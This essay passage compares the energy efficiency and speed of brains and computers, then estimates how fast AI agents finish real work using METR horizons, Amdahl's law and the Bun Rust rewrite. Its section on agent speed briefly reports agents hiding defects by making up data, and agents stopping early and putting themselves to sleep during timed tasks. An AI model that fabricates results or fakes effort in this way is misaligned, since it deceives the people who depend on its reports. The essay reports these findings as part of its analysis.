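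Another commenter traced the tile model to work by Cavin and Zhirnov on the smallest possible switches. They calculated the energy needed to copy a switch's output to about four neighbours packed as tightly as possible. For longer wires, they use the same formula as Byrnes.

In July 2023, Gietelink Oldenziel awarded $150 each to Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Ege Erdil, who had suggested testing the claim on a cable. Cannell paid part of the prize money. The prizes were for new technical arguments, so they didn't settle who was right. But Gietelink Oldenziel, who had once given a talk on Cannell's views, wrote that he had become much more sceptical and that the tile model seemed "likely invalid". He described himself as a layman, so the cable and the circuit theory are better reasons to doubt the model than his opinion. He still thought many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs were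 sensible.

### Different meanings of "limit"

Much of the remaining disagreement is about which minimum to use. The table compares the brain's energy per synaptic operation with several candidates.

| Minimum for one synaptic operation | Joules | Brain's energy as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Erase one bit | 3 × 10^-21 | 10 million to 100 million |
| Multiply two 8-bit numbers and erase 16 bits (DaemonicSigil) | 5 × 10^-20 | 600,000 to 6 million |
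| Multiply with 100,000 charged particles (Cannell) | 1.6 × 10^-15 | 18 to 180 |
| The same, with a share of the wires (Cannell) | 3 × 10^-15 | 10 to 100 |

Levy and Calvert, whose energy budget for the cortex appeared earlier, report that a neuron's computation is 10^8 times less energy-efficient than the ideal. A rough check gives a similar number. If the cortex uses 0.1 watts for computation and its 16 billion neurons each fire once a second, computation uses about 6 picojoules per spike, enough to erase 2 billion bits at the physical minimum. If each spike conveys an estimate worth several bits, the neuron uses a few hundred million times the minimum energy per bit.

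This is consistent with Cannell's figure because his minimum is about a million times the Landauer limit. A brain that uses 100 times his minimum therefore uses 100 million times the energy of erasing one bit. Yudkowsky's half a million is close to the lower end of the second row, so it also fits the same measurements.

DaemonicSigil and Cannell largely agree on the physics of recovering energy. Both accept that a reversible machine could use less energy than Cannell's minimum, and that nobody knows how to build a practical one. Cannell conceded in their exchange that he should say "limits for conventional computation". They disagreed about how much heat a signal in a wire has to produce, and Cannell's original claim about that was wrong. How precisely a synapse needs to multiply is an open question in neuroscience.

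### Claims of near-perfect efficiency

A few papers go much further than Cannell and place the brain at or near the Landauer limit. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that the cortex could carry out more than 1.2 × 10^21 logical operations a second. They get this figure by dividing the 3.7 watts they estimate is available for spikes by the energy needed to erase one bit. They propose that each operation is a proton tunneling between two charged sites in the voltage-sensing part of an ion channel.

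Dividing by the limit guarantees a result at the limit, so the same calculation would also put a 3.7-watt lamp there. To show that the brain reaches the limit, researchers would need evidence that each tunnelling proton carries out a separate logical step whose result the brain uses. That seems unlikely, because many channels open during a spike in response to the same rise in voltage, so their protons would mostly repeat the same information.

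In *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, Ma and Guo (2025) simulate small groups of neurons arranged in spheres and use them to build a theory in which the brain performs up to 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s. They calculate that this needs at least 2.37 watts. The brain uses about 3 watts for computing and communication, so they put its efficiency at 79%.

Ma and Guo's figures imply that each FLOP erases 128 bits, the size of two 64-bit numbers. Nothing suggests that synapses are that precise. If the brain performs 7 × 10^14 operations a second and each erases 16 bits, the minimum power falls to about 0.00003 watts and the efficiency to 0.001%. Some of the paper's storage calculations also assume that neurons can distinguish spikes whose timing differs by only the Planck time, about 5 × 10^-44 seconds, although a spike lasts a thousandth of a second. Ma and Guo treat the closeness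 to Landauer's limit as support for their theory, but it would be better evidence if they had measured the brain's computation independently.

### Room for improvement in conventional chips

Chips are about as far from the Landauer limit as the brain is. At the Rubin site described earlier, each 8-bit multiply-add takes about 0.29 picojoules, which at the limit would be enough to erase 100 million bits at room temperature. In 2020, Wolpert put the gap for silicon at seven or eight powers of ten. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, still describe such limits as conceptual benchmarks that current hardware is far from reaching.

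Chips of the present kind have much less room to improve. Cannell estimated that a GPU in 2021 moved a few hundred electrons each time a transistor switched, when one could in theory be enough. After allowing for wires, he thought GPUs were probably closer to 10 than to 100 times their practical limit. Nvidia's figures for 8-bit arithmetic rose by a factor of about 2.7 from the Blackwell server to the Rubin site. At that rate, chips would close a gap of 10 times in two or three generations and a gap of 100 times in about five. They could keep improving for longer, though, because some of the gain comes from better designs rather than from transistors that use less energy.

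With normal transistors, lowering the voltage would save only a modest amount of energy. Cannell gives 1 volt as a typical value, and lowering it to Byrnes's 500 millivolts would cut the energy by a factor of four. Below that, too much current leaks through a transistor when it should be off. Byrnes lists several ways around this, including switches that move mechanically, transistors that rely on quantum tunnelling, and tiny converters that raise a wire's low voltage just before it reaches a transistor. Researchers have built prototypes of some of these. Any of them could in principle remove most of the energy lost in wires, but a chip would need billions of these parts to work reliably and cheaply, and he doesn't expect this soon.

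Shortening the wires between processor and memory would save energy without any new physics. Cannell puts the distance from a large GPU's processor to its memory at about 3 centimetres, so moving a bit that far takes 3 picojoules at 100 femtojoules per millimetre. If the memory sat a tenth of a millimetre above the processor, moving a bit would take 0.01 picojoules. However, stacked chips are harder to cool because they produce more heat under the same surface area.

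### Optical links and superconductors

Light can carry a bit a long way with very little loss, so the energy an optical link uses depends mostly on the equipment at each end. Optical links therefore suit connections between chips. Inside a chip, most wires are far shorter than the distance at which light would save energy, and optical components are too big. Cannell points out that the wavelength of light is about 1,000 times the scale of the electronic parts. Byrnes agrees, and in 2023 he knew of no plan for optical links that could replace 90% of the wiring on a chip.

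Optical links can save at most the energy that a system uses to send data over long links. If sending data between accelerators takes a tenth of a system's energy, optical links that used no energy would cut the total by a tenth.

Superconducting wires lose almost no energy, and DaemonicSigil thinks Cannell dismissed them too quickly, because some materials superconduct at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. But a refrigerator has to move any heat the chip produces up to room temperature. An ideal refrigerator needs 2.9 joules of work to move each joule from 77 kelvins to 300, and real ones need more. A cold chip would have to cut its energy use by at least a factor of four to save any energy overall. Cooling can't get around the Landauer limit either, because the refrigerator uses up whatever energy the chip saves by erasing bits at a low temperature.

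### Reversible computing

Reversible computing, the speciality of Michael Frank (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank, January 22, 2020*, 2020), aims to avoid erasing bits. An ordinary AND gate outputs 0 for three of its four pairs of inputs, so you can't tell from a 0 which pair went in. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs. One such gate takes two bits, leaves the first unchanged, and flips the second if the first is 1. Applying it twice restores the original pair.

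A long computation built from such gates fills memory with intermediate results. Wolpert objects that the machine has to erase them before it can be used again, which would cancel the savings. Charles Bennett showed that the machine can avoid most of this erasure by copying the answer and then running the computation backwards, which returns the intermediate memory to its blank state. According to Riedel, this makes a large computation at worst about two to three times slower. The machine still has to erase old inputs and answers, but Riedel notes that these are usually much smaller than the intermediate results. Riedel's argument seems stronger on this point.

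It is easy to overstate the efficiency of a reversible machine by leaving out some of the energy it needs. Takahashi and Hayashi show that a device supplied with blank memory can record any number of bits while releasing almost no heat, but preparing that memory takes energy. They therefore apply Landauer-type limits only to machines that reuse their memory, and count the energy needed to reset it.

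Building a reversible computer is much harder than designing its logic. Conventional circuits remove small errors at every step by forcing each signal back to a clean 0 or 1, which erases the noise and releases heat. A reversible circuit lets noise build up unless it corrects errors separately, and the correction uses energy. Kaplan points to quantum computers, which are also reversible and which researchers have struggled to keep running for long. Wolpert said in 2020 that most physicists in his field regarded reversible computing as a non-starter, and Cannell described the field in 2023 as roughly one researcher, Frank, and some graduate students.

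Avoiding erasure would also save very little on today's chips. The 100-billion-parameter language model from the earlier example uses about 0.2 joules per token. If each of its 10^11 multiply-adds erases 16 bits, the Landauer limit for the token is about 5 billionths of a joule, or one 40-millionth of the energy the model uses. Nearly all of the 0.2 joules goes to charging wires and transistors.

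Reversible circuits could help sooner if they recovered some of this charge. Raising a voltage gradually wastes less energy than switching it suddenly, and a circuit that takes ten times as long to charge loses roughly a tenth as much. But it also does a tenth of the work per second, so the same throughput would require ten times as many chips. Byrnes considers gradual charging unrealistic for ordinary chips. In the prize discussion, he also pointed out that a machine with a person's abilities could use 1,000 times as much power as a brain and still cost less per hour in electricity than the minimum wage where he lives. Few data centres would have reason to buy more chips to save electricity while chips remain scarce and expensive compared with the electricity they use.

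## Signal speed, response time and rate of thought

Where electricity is cheap, users may care more about a machine's speed than its energy use. The parts of a computer are about a million times as fast as those of a brain. Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* says neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second and axons carry signals at up to about 100 metres a second. Computer clocks run at a billion or more cycles a second, and signals travel along wires at roughly half the speed of light, or 150 million metres a second.

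The brain's figures are maximums. An average cortical neuron fires about once a second, and thin axons without insulation carry spikes at only about a metre a second. But Cannell points out that brains and computers are both about as large as their fastest signals allow, because a signal can cross either one in roughly the time each takes for its shortest step. A fast axon carries a spike 10 centimetres in a thousandth of a second, and a wire carries a signal about 15 centimetres in a billionth of a second.

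### From clock cycles to words

A language model writes far more slowly than its chip's clock runs, because one token takes a great many clock cycles. The model computes each token in a series of layers, and each layer needs the output of the one before. It can't start the next token until it has finished the last. Loading the parameters from memory also takes time, so each token takes at least

t = bytes of parameters in use / memory bandwidth

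Olin-Ammentorp gives the example of a model with 10 billion 8-bit parameters, which take up 10 gigabytes. An H100 reads 3.3 terabytes a second, so each token takes at least 3 milliseconds. A model with 100 billion 16-bit parameters takes up 200 gigabytes and fits on one AMD MI455X, a current chip that reads 23.3 terabytes a second. Each token then takes at least 8.6 milliseconds, so the chip can produce at most 116 tokens, or 58 words, a second.

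If this model has 100 layers, each layer takes about 0.09 milliseconds, or 86,000 cycles of a one-gigahertz clock. Cannell estimates that the equivalent step in the brain, in which one region gathers a few spikes and passes on its result, takes about 10 milliseconds. The table follows the gap from single parts up to finished answers. It uses 200 words a minute for speech and 238 for reading, a figure for non-fiction from Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*

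| | Machine | Person | Machine faster by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock cycle, or shortest gap between spikes | 1 nanosecond | 1 millisecond | 1,000,000 |
| One layer, or one step between brain regions | 0.09 milliseconds | 10 milliseconds | 120 |
| Produce one word | 17 milliseconds | 300 milliseconds | 17 |
| Answer a hard question in 50 words | 87 seconds | 315 seconds | 3.6 |
| Read 1,000 words | 0.4 seconds | 252 seconds | 630 |

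In the hard question, taken from the earlier energy comparison, the model writes 5,000 hidden words and the person thinks for five minutes. The hidden words remove most of the model's speed advantage. The model reads much faster than it writes because the chip loads the parameters only once for a whole document, so arithmetic limits the reading speed. The reading time is 0.4 seconds if the chip sustains 10^15 FLOP/s.

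The times for writing are lower limits, because batching (processing many users' requests together) slows each user's output. In tests by Chung and colleagues, two H100s could give each of 128 users a token from a Qwen model at least every 50 milliseconds. That is 600 words a minute per user, three times the speed of speech and two and a half times the speed of reading. A company gains little from going faster if its customers read the output. Extra speed is more useful for software agents, which act on text that nobody needs to read.

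Newer chips speed up a given model, but developers also build larger models to fill the extra memory. An H100 takes 24 milliseconds to read all 80 gigabytes of its memory once, and an MI455X takes 19 milliseconds to read all 432 gigabytes. A model that fills either chip and uses all of its parameters for each token can write only about 40 to 55 tokens a second.

### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, measure human speed in bits, which are better than words for comparing speech with tasks such as typing, solving puzzles or playing video games. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. Zheng and Meister conclude that people act on about 10 bits a second in almost any task, while their senses take in about a billion.

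To measure a person's rate, Zheng and Meister ask how many different things the person might do in the next second and how likely each one is. The uncertainty, or entropy, is

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

where p(a) is the probability of action a. They then subtract H(A|C), the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the task and everything the person has done so far. If the person makes no mistakes, that remainder is zero.

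The task determines which differences in a person's actions count toward the information rate. A fast typist copying a manuscript produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. A keyboard has dozens of keys, but English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the rate is 10 bits a second. How hard the typist strikes each key doesn't affect the text, so it adds no bits. Meister told The Transmitter that the typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, which is equivalent to about 10 bits.

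Zheng and Meister used competition records to measure how fast people take in information without using their hands. In blindfold cubing, a player studies a scrambled Rubik's Cube and then solves it without looking. The table shows some of their calculations.

| Activity | Calculation | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Copying text on a keyboard | 10 characters a second at 1 bit each | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's Cube | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 12 |
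| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 226 bits in 12.7 seconds | 18 |
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 bits in 5 minutes | 5 |

Other activities give higher rates, including 28 to 45 bits a second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. Zheng and Meister's figure for speech is 39, but this overlooks much of the redundancy in language. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites 39 bits a second for the sounds of speech and about 13 for the words. A few of the inputs are also doubtful. Zheng and Meister give 7 bits a second for top Tetris players, although three or four pieces a second with 36 possible placements each would give 15 to 21. A range of 5 to 50 bits a second would describe the results better than a single figure of 10, but these rates are still tiny compared with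 what the senses take in.

The billion bits come from the eye's light-sensitive cells. One eye has 6 million cones, the cells used for colour and fine detail, and each can transmit about 270 bits a second. Much of this never reaches the brain. Zheng and Meister put the capacity of the optic nerve at 100 million bits a second or less, and Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate of 10 million, scaled up from recordings in guinea pigs. So the ratio of input to behaviour is a hundred million at the cones but perhaps only a million at the optic nerve.

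### Objections to the figure

Zheng and Meister argue that an illusion makes many people feel they take in far more than 10 bits a second. A whole scene looks sharp and colourful at a glance, but the eye sees fine detail only near the centre of gaze, and people who close their eyes at a dinner party can describe little of what was in front of them.

The rate of unconscious processing is harder to estimate. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, found the result for conscious tasks "airtight" but thought that including activities such as walking could give much higher rates, according to the university's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). Paradromics, a brain implant company, calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits a second, assuming 14 groups of joints with 10 possible positions each, measured 10 times a second.

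The 465 bits are an upper limit, because the calculation treats every position as equally likely. A knee is usually close to where it was a tenth of a second ago, and it moves together with the hip and ankle. Treating every key on a keyboard as equally likely would inflate the typist's rate in the same way. But walking uses a continuous stream of signals from the eyes, inner ears and feet, and a measure based on deliberate choices omits nearly all of it.

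Zheng and Meister's reply about unconscious processing deals mainly with learning. In one experiment, kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, and their visual cortex partly reorganised to match. If the range of angles the kittens saw shrank from 180 degrees to 40, learning this took only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. The example shows that a large change in the brain's wiring can represent little information, but it doesn't measure how much information a person uses briefly while walking and then forgets.

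Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts 10 bits per second as a measure of high-level choices. Someone solving a Rubik's Cube decides only a few times a second which face to turn. The spinal cord, the cerebellum, the sense of touch and the cube's mechanism handle the rest, and the rate doesn't include that work. Jiang also notes that all the estimates come from people acting through ordinary bodies, so they can't rule out that the brain forms plans at a faster rate.

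If the hands and mouth limit how fast people can express their thoughts, a direct connection to the brain might let them communicate faster. Elon Musk has given this as a purpose of his brain-implant company, Neuralink. Zheng and Meister predict that he would communicate at about 10 bits a second with or without the implant. They note that people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded spend about as long studying the cube as turning it, which would be surprising if movement were the main limit. The speech implant they cite reached 62 words a minute, half the typist's speed, but it was built for patients who struggle to speak, so it is a poor test of how fast a healthy brain could communicate.

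Zheng and Meister use the same figure to estimate how much a person knows. At 10 bits a second, day and night for 100 years, a person would take in less than 4 gigabytes. The brain's synapses could hold more than 10,000 times as much. Cannell counts everything a person sees over a lifetime, after compression, and gets about 10^15 bits, or 125 terabytes, which he thinks probably explains why the brain has so many synapses. His total seems too high as an estimate of what people remember, since they forget most of what they see. The 4 gigabytes may be too low, because it rests on what memory champions can recite, which leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle.

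Even a low rate of output can require a lot of computation. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, used 650,000 artificial neurons to reduce the 1.2 million bits in each picture to the 10 needed to choose one of about 1,000 labels. Zheng and Meister still find the brain puzzling, because that many neurons would fill only a few square millimetres of cortex, so a brain should have room to run many such networks at once. Meister told Scientific American that the gap would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, and called the reason they can't "a deep mystery".

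Machines already work in parallel in this way. At one bit per character, the model that writes 58 words a second produces about 290 bits a second, 29 times the typist's rate, and batching lets the same chip write many different texts at once. These rates are comparable only if the texts are equally good, because a program printing random letters would produce more bits per character than any writer.

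### A mind run a million times faster

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have considered a machine that thinks like a person but much faster. Bostrom calls it a speed superintelligence. At a million times human speed, a year of thought would take 32 seconds and a 40-year career would take 21 minutes. A one-second pause in a conversation would feel to the machine like eleven and a half days.

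The factor of a million comes from comparing neurons with transistors. If someone replaced every neuron and synapse with an electronic part that did the same job a million times as fast, the whole brain would think a million times as fast. The argument is sound except that it leaves out the power such a machine would need and the time signals would take to cross it.

Cannell argues that the brain is slow in order to save energy. Circuits running at the brain's very low voltages could still switch about a thousand times as fast as neurons, so low voltage doesn't explain the brain's slowness. But each step uses energy, so taking more steps per second uses more power. He estimates that a brain-like machine, with memory and computation together in each synapse, would draw 10 watts at the brain's speed, 10 kilowatts at a thousand times that speed and 10 megawatts at a million times.

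Heat then limits how small the machine can be. A brain-sized device giving off 10 kilowatts would emit about as much heat per unit of surface as a modern GPU, which engineers can cool. At 10 megawatts, Cannell calculates that its surface would be hotter than the sun's. His calculation assumes the device loses heat only by radiation, but a real machine could be cooled by pumping coolant through it or spread over a larger volume.

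Spreading a machine's parts farther apart slows it somewhat, because signals take longer to travel between them. At half the speed of light, a signal crosses a machine 10 metres wide in about 67 nanoseconds. A fast axon takes a millisecond to carry a signal across a brain, about 15,000 times as long. A room-sized machine could therefore think thousands of times as fast as a person before the delay between its parts became the main obstacle. A millionfold speed-up would need a machine about as small as a brain.

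### Speed against memory

Present-day accelerators keep parameters in separate memory, so for them the trade-off is much harsher. If moving one bit takes energy e, and the machine reads a memory of M bits f times a second, the power needed is at least

P = e × M × f

With P and e fixed, doubling the speed means halving the memory. Cannell thinks the brain's balance between the two is better, because a very large memory read slowly is more useful for learning than a small one read quickly. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, has a small network that is read quickly. By Cannell's figures, it reached the level of human champions at Go in about 30 hours, while a professional needs about ten years, or 88,000 hours. No network of the brain's size has shown a similar speedup in learning.

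Cannell calculates that reading 10^15 bits, enough for a brain-sized network, from memory 3 centimetres away takes nearly 3,000 joules. Doing this 100 times a second, roughly the pace of the brain's own steps, takes 300 kilowatts. In 2021 a single GPU could do enough arithmetic for such a network but had less than a thousandth of the memory, so he expected the network to need about 1,000 GPUs. Together these could do a thousand times more arithmetic than one mind at human speed could use. The spare arithmetic can't make that mind faster, because its speed is limited by how fast memory can be read. But the GPUs can apply each parameter to a thousand minds as it arrives, just as batching does for a thousand users, so they run 1,000 copies at human speed.

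Current hardware has the same limit. The two Helios racks that match the lower estimate of the brain's storage would take 18 milliseconds to read that much data once, so they would run a network of that size at a little over half the brain's speed.

Adding chips can also speed up a single copy if each chip holds less of the network. With 20 racks instead of two, each chip would hold a tenth as much and finish reading in 1.8 milliseconds, so the network would run at more than five times the brain's speed. The chips have to exchange results after every step, and with enough chips these exchanges would take longer than the reading. Before then, the main obstacle is inefficiency, because most of the arithmetic units would sit idle and the single copy would use the full energy of every read instead of sharing it with other copies.

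A sped-up mind might still be worth the price. At Cannell's figure of 3,000 joules per read, one mind running a thousand times as fast as a person would need 300 megawatts for memory alone, three times the power of the Rubin site described earlier. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost $30,000 an hour. But each hour would yield a thousand hours of thought at $30 each, less than many professionals charge. The chips would cost much more than the electricity. A thousand copies running at ordinary speed would need about a megawatt in total, or 10 cents of electricity per hour of thought. The faster mind would therefore be worth using only for work that was urgent and hard to divide.

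Machines could also use less energy. Only about 1% of the brain's neurons fire in any 10 milliseconds, so a machine that read only the synapses of those neurons could in principle cut the energy a hundredfold. GPUs are bad at reading small scattered pieces of memory, so this would probably take neuromorphic hardware. Cannell's argument is therefore a good guide to what GPU operators will choose to do, but it doesn't set a general limit on how fast a machine can think.

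### Faster steps, fewer steps and more copies

A machine can finish a job sooner than a person by taking each step faster, needing fewer steps, or dividing the work among copies of itself.

On the hard question from the first table, the model passes through about a million layers in sequence to write its 5,050 words. A person takes 315 seconds, which is enough time for about 31,500 brain steps of 10 milliseconds each. The model's steps are about 120 times as fast, but it takes 32 times as many, so it is less than four times as fast overall. If developers trained it to reach the same answer with a tenth of the hidden words, it would finish in about nine seconds on the same chip.

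Cannell doubts that machines can work in far fewer steps than brains. People recognise objects and perform other complex tasks in a tenth of a second to a second, which gives the brain time for only about ten to a hundred steps. He concludes that the brain is close to the minimum, and that the fastest possible minds will have to work in a similar way.

That inference is weaker than the estimate behind it. A brain has to use methods with few steps because its steps are slow. If recognising an animal took 1,000 steps in sequence, a brain would need ten seconds, which could be too long if the animal were dangerous. A chip could run 1,000 steps of a microsecond each in a millisecond. Such a method might also need much less memory. A calculator, for example, works out each product in a series of very fast steps, so it doesn't need to store the multiplication table that a child memorises.

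Language models can already use fast serial methods by writing a program and running it. To find every repeated name in a list of a million, for example, a model can write a short program that sorts the list in about a second, instead of reading it one token at a time. The gain in speed is enormous for arithmetic, searching and simulation, but much smaller for work that has no fast program, such as judging whether an essay is persuasive. Nobody knows how much of human thought such programs could replace, so it is hard to say how much faster than a brain an equally capable machine could be.

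Running many copies of a program doesn't make each one think faster, but it shortens jobs that divide easily. Zheng and Meister point out that even chess grandmasters consider moves one at a time, whereas a thousand copies of a program could each examine a different move or reply. The gain depends on how much of the job has to happen in order. A thousand copies can proofread a thousand-page manuscript in the time one copy takes to read a page, but they can't speed up a mathematical proof in which every line depends on the line before. If 5% of a job has to happen in order, a thousand copies can finish it at most about 20 times as fast as one.

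## How quickly autonomous software agents finish work

It is harder to find out how quickly an agent finishes a whole job than how quickly it produces tokens. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, publishes a "time horizon" for leading models, which people often mistake for a measure of how quickly agents finish work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which an agent should succeed half the time. An agent with a 12-hour horizon can do about half of the tasks that take an expert 12 hours, but it might take an hour or a day to finish one.

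METR reports that software agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. It gives no exact times because these vary too much with the company running the model and the software around it. Much of the speed advantage comes from taking fewer actions, since agents often write a program in one go and have less to look up.

The human times are uncertain too. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks, but they are new to the project, so they probably take longer than an experienced employee would. METR (2026) estimates that other reasonable ways of counting human time could change the horizon by a factor of more than 1.25. Estimated times are less reliable than measured ones. For 96 tasks in *APEX-Agents* (2026), a test based on consulting, banking and law, experts estimated an average of 1.70 hours, but other experts who did the tasks took an average of 1.37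 hours.

### Agents and people on the same tasks

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared agents and people on data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The agents took 88.3% less time, making them about 8.5 times as fast, and cost 90% to 96% less. But their work was worse, and they sometimes hid the defects by making up data.

More recent agents did better on eight building-engineering projects, such as forecasting energy use and planning control schedules. Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Buildrix*, found that agents took nine minutes and cost $0.58 per attempt on average, while the engineers who had done the original projects reported spending 8 to 160 hours. These times imply that the agents were 50 to 1,000 times as fast. If the engineers overstated their hours by a quarter, the lower figure would still be about 40. The agents scored 78 out of 100 and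 the engineers 84.

That speed depended on someone first writing down exactly what the job required. The agents succeeded 5% of the time with the engineers' original requests and 76% of the time after a language model had questioned the engineers and rewritten the requests. If every attempt had a 5% chance of success, an agent would need 20 attempts on average, which would take three hours. The nine-minute figure also excludes the time the engineers spent answering questions.

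Agents can be much slower than people at using graphical programs. In *OSExpert* (2026), they took about 5 to 50 times as long as experts. One agent built on GPT-5, a 2025 model, averaged 998 seconds on a set of tasks that experts finished in 18. The agents were slow partly because they kept retrying steps that had failed. Newer models may have narrowed the gap, but an agent probably still works fastest when it can write a program for the job instead of using the mouse.

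An agent's running time also depends on when it chooses to stop. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to work on tasks for set periods, from about a minute to 60 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra typically missed the requested time by a factor of 1.2, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 by a factor of 2.9. When the requested time for the same task was 16 times as long, Astra ran 12 times as long and Fable less than twice as long. But in 14 of the 158 Astra runs they reviewed, the agent appeared to finish early and then put itself to sleep. Running time is therefore a poor measure of how much work an agent has done.

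### Amdahl's law

Speeding up one part of a job leaves the other parts as slow as before. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the effect on the whole. If a part that takes a fraction p of the time becomes s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a job takes a person ten hours, and an agent can do eight of those hours' work 50 times as fast. The eight hours shrink to about ten minutes, but the other two remain, so the job takes 2.16 hours and the speed-up is about 4.6. An infinitely fast agent would raise the speed-up only to 5.

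| Share of the job the agent does | Agent 10 times as fast | Agent 50 times as fast | Agent infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 14.5 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 33.6 | 100 |

Once an agent is 50 times as fast as a person, giving it a larger share of the job helps far more than making it faster. Raising that share from 80% to 95% triples the overall speed-up.

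Experiments, software builds, tests, human review and waiting for other people are usually the parts that stay slow. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that spent about ten weeks designing and testing neural networks. Roughly 90% of that time went on training the networks or waiting for a free machine, so an infinitely fast agent would have saved only about a week. More hardware might have saved more, since the project used about 2,400 GPU-hours, an average of only one or two GPUs at a time. But the typical run took two and a half hours, and an agent can't run two experiments at once if it needs the result of the first to plan the second.

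Waiting for people to reply can take up even more of the total time. If an agent has nine minutes of work to do and a client takes four hours to answer its one question, the job takes 249 minutes. Doubling the agent's speed would save less than 2% of that.

### Rewriting Bun

Bun is a program that runs software written in JavaScript. Its creator used Anthropic's model Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many memory errors (Sumner, 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*). The work took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, or 33 times as long.

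That estimate is his own, and he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. But the new version works well enough to use. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in the released version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. At that pace, the million lines that Sumner finally merged would have taken 13 hours. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts the writing at about two days and the fixing of compiler errors at about 12 hours. That leaves more than eight days for preparation, running tests and fixing the problems they exposed, so the project would still have taken nine days even if the agents had written the code instantly.

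Ordinary computing problems caused some of the delays. Sumner had left the disk at its default speed, and one slow search command could freeze it for minutes. Some tests took more than a minute each, others read and wrote gigabytes of data, and the machine ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

### What many copies add

Sumner used about 50 workflows over the 11 days, each of which repeated a cycle of writing and reviewing. Up to four ran at once, each with 16 copies of Claude, for a maximum of 64 copies. His first attempt failed within about two minutes because the copies shared one folder, where one copy set aside others' unsaved changes and another threw changes away. He banned the commands responsible and gave each workflow its own folder, since the disk was too small to give every copy one.

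Many of the copies also spent their time checking each other's work. After the translation, the code had about 16,000 compiler errors, which Sumner divided among the 64 copies, working in 16 groups of four. In each group, one copy fixed errors, two looked for mistakes in the fixes, and one applied their corrections. The copies also had to share the compiler, which ran only at the start of each round to keep them from interfering with each other.

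The agents saved changes to the code 695 times in their busiest hour, but only about 25 times an hour on average. Saved changes vary in size, so counting them is a crude measure of progress. The difference still fits the order of the work, since translating separate files is easier to divide among agents than tracking down the last failing tests.

The Bun translation was also unusually well suited to multiple copies of an agent. It had three things that a team designing a new product lacks at the start: 1,448 files that agents could translate separately, an old version that defined what the new one should do, and a test suite with more than a million checks.

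METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals the next problem. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a long task, because copies of an agent could work on them in parallel.

Running several copies on the same task and keeping the best result helps less than a 50% success rate suggests. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On METR's tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third, so repeated attempts could help only with the rest.

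The number of copies can be far larger than Sumner's 64. METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages in one incident.

### Code written and software released

Most companies' work is harder to divide than a translation, and their gains are smaller. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year. The company counted pull requests, the sets of code changes that a developer submits for review before they join the main program.

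Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. This took ten months, and AI may not explain all of it. He and colleagues made a more cautious estimate of 1.46 times by comparing developers with coworkers in the same month. The developers don't seem to have inflated the count by splitting up their work, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry, since the company didn't limit spending on AI tools.

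Human review didn't keep up with the company's pull requests, which grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from 19% to 84%. People commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, but about nine times as many went through without any human review.

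Amdahl's law assumes that the slow part of a job, here human review, takes as long as before. But pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the final decision. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) quotes similar results from Faros AI, a company that sells tools for tracking software teams. Teams that made heavy use of AI merged 98% more pull requests and completed 21% more tasks, but review time rose by 91%.

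The company that He and colleagues studied didn't undo a larger share of its changes after it shifted to automated review. That is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but it doesn't rule out that the code is slowly becoming harder to maintain.

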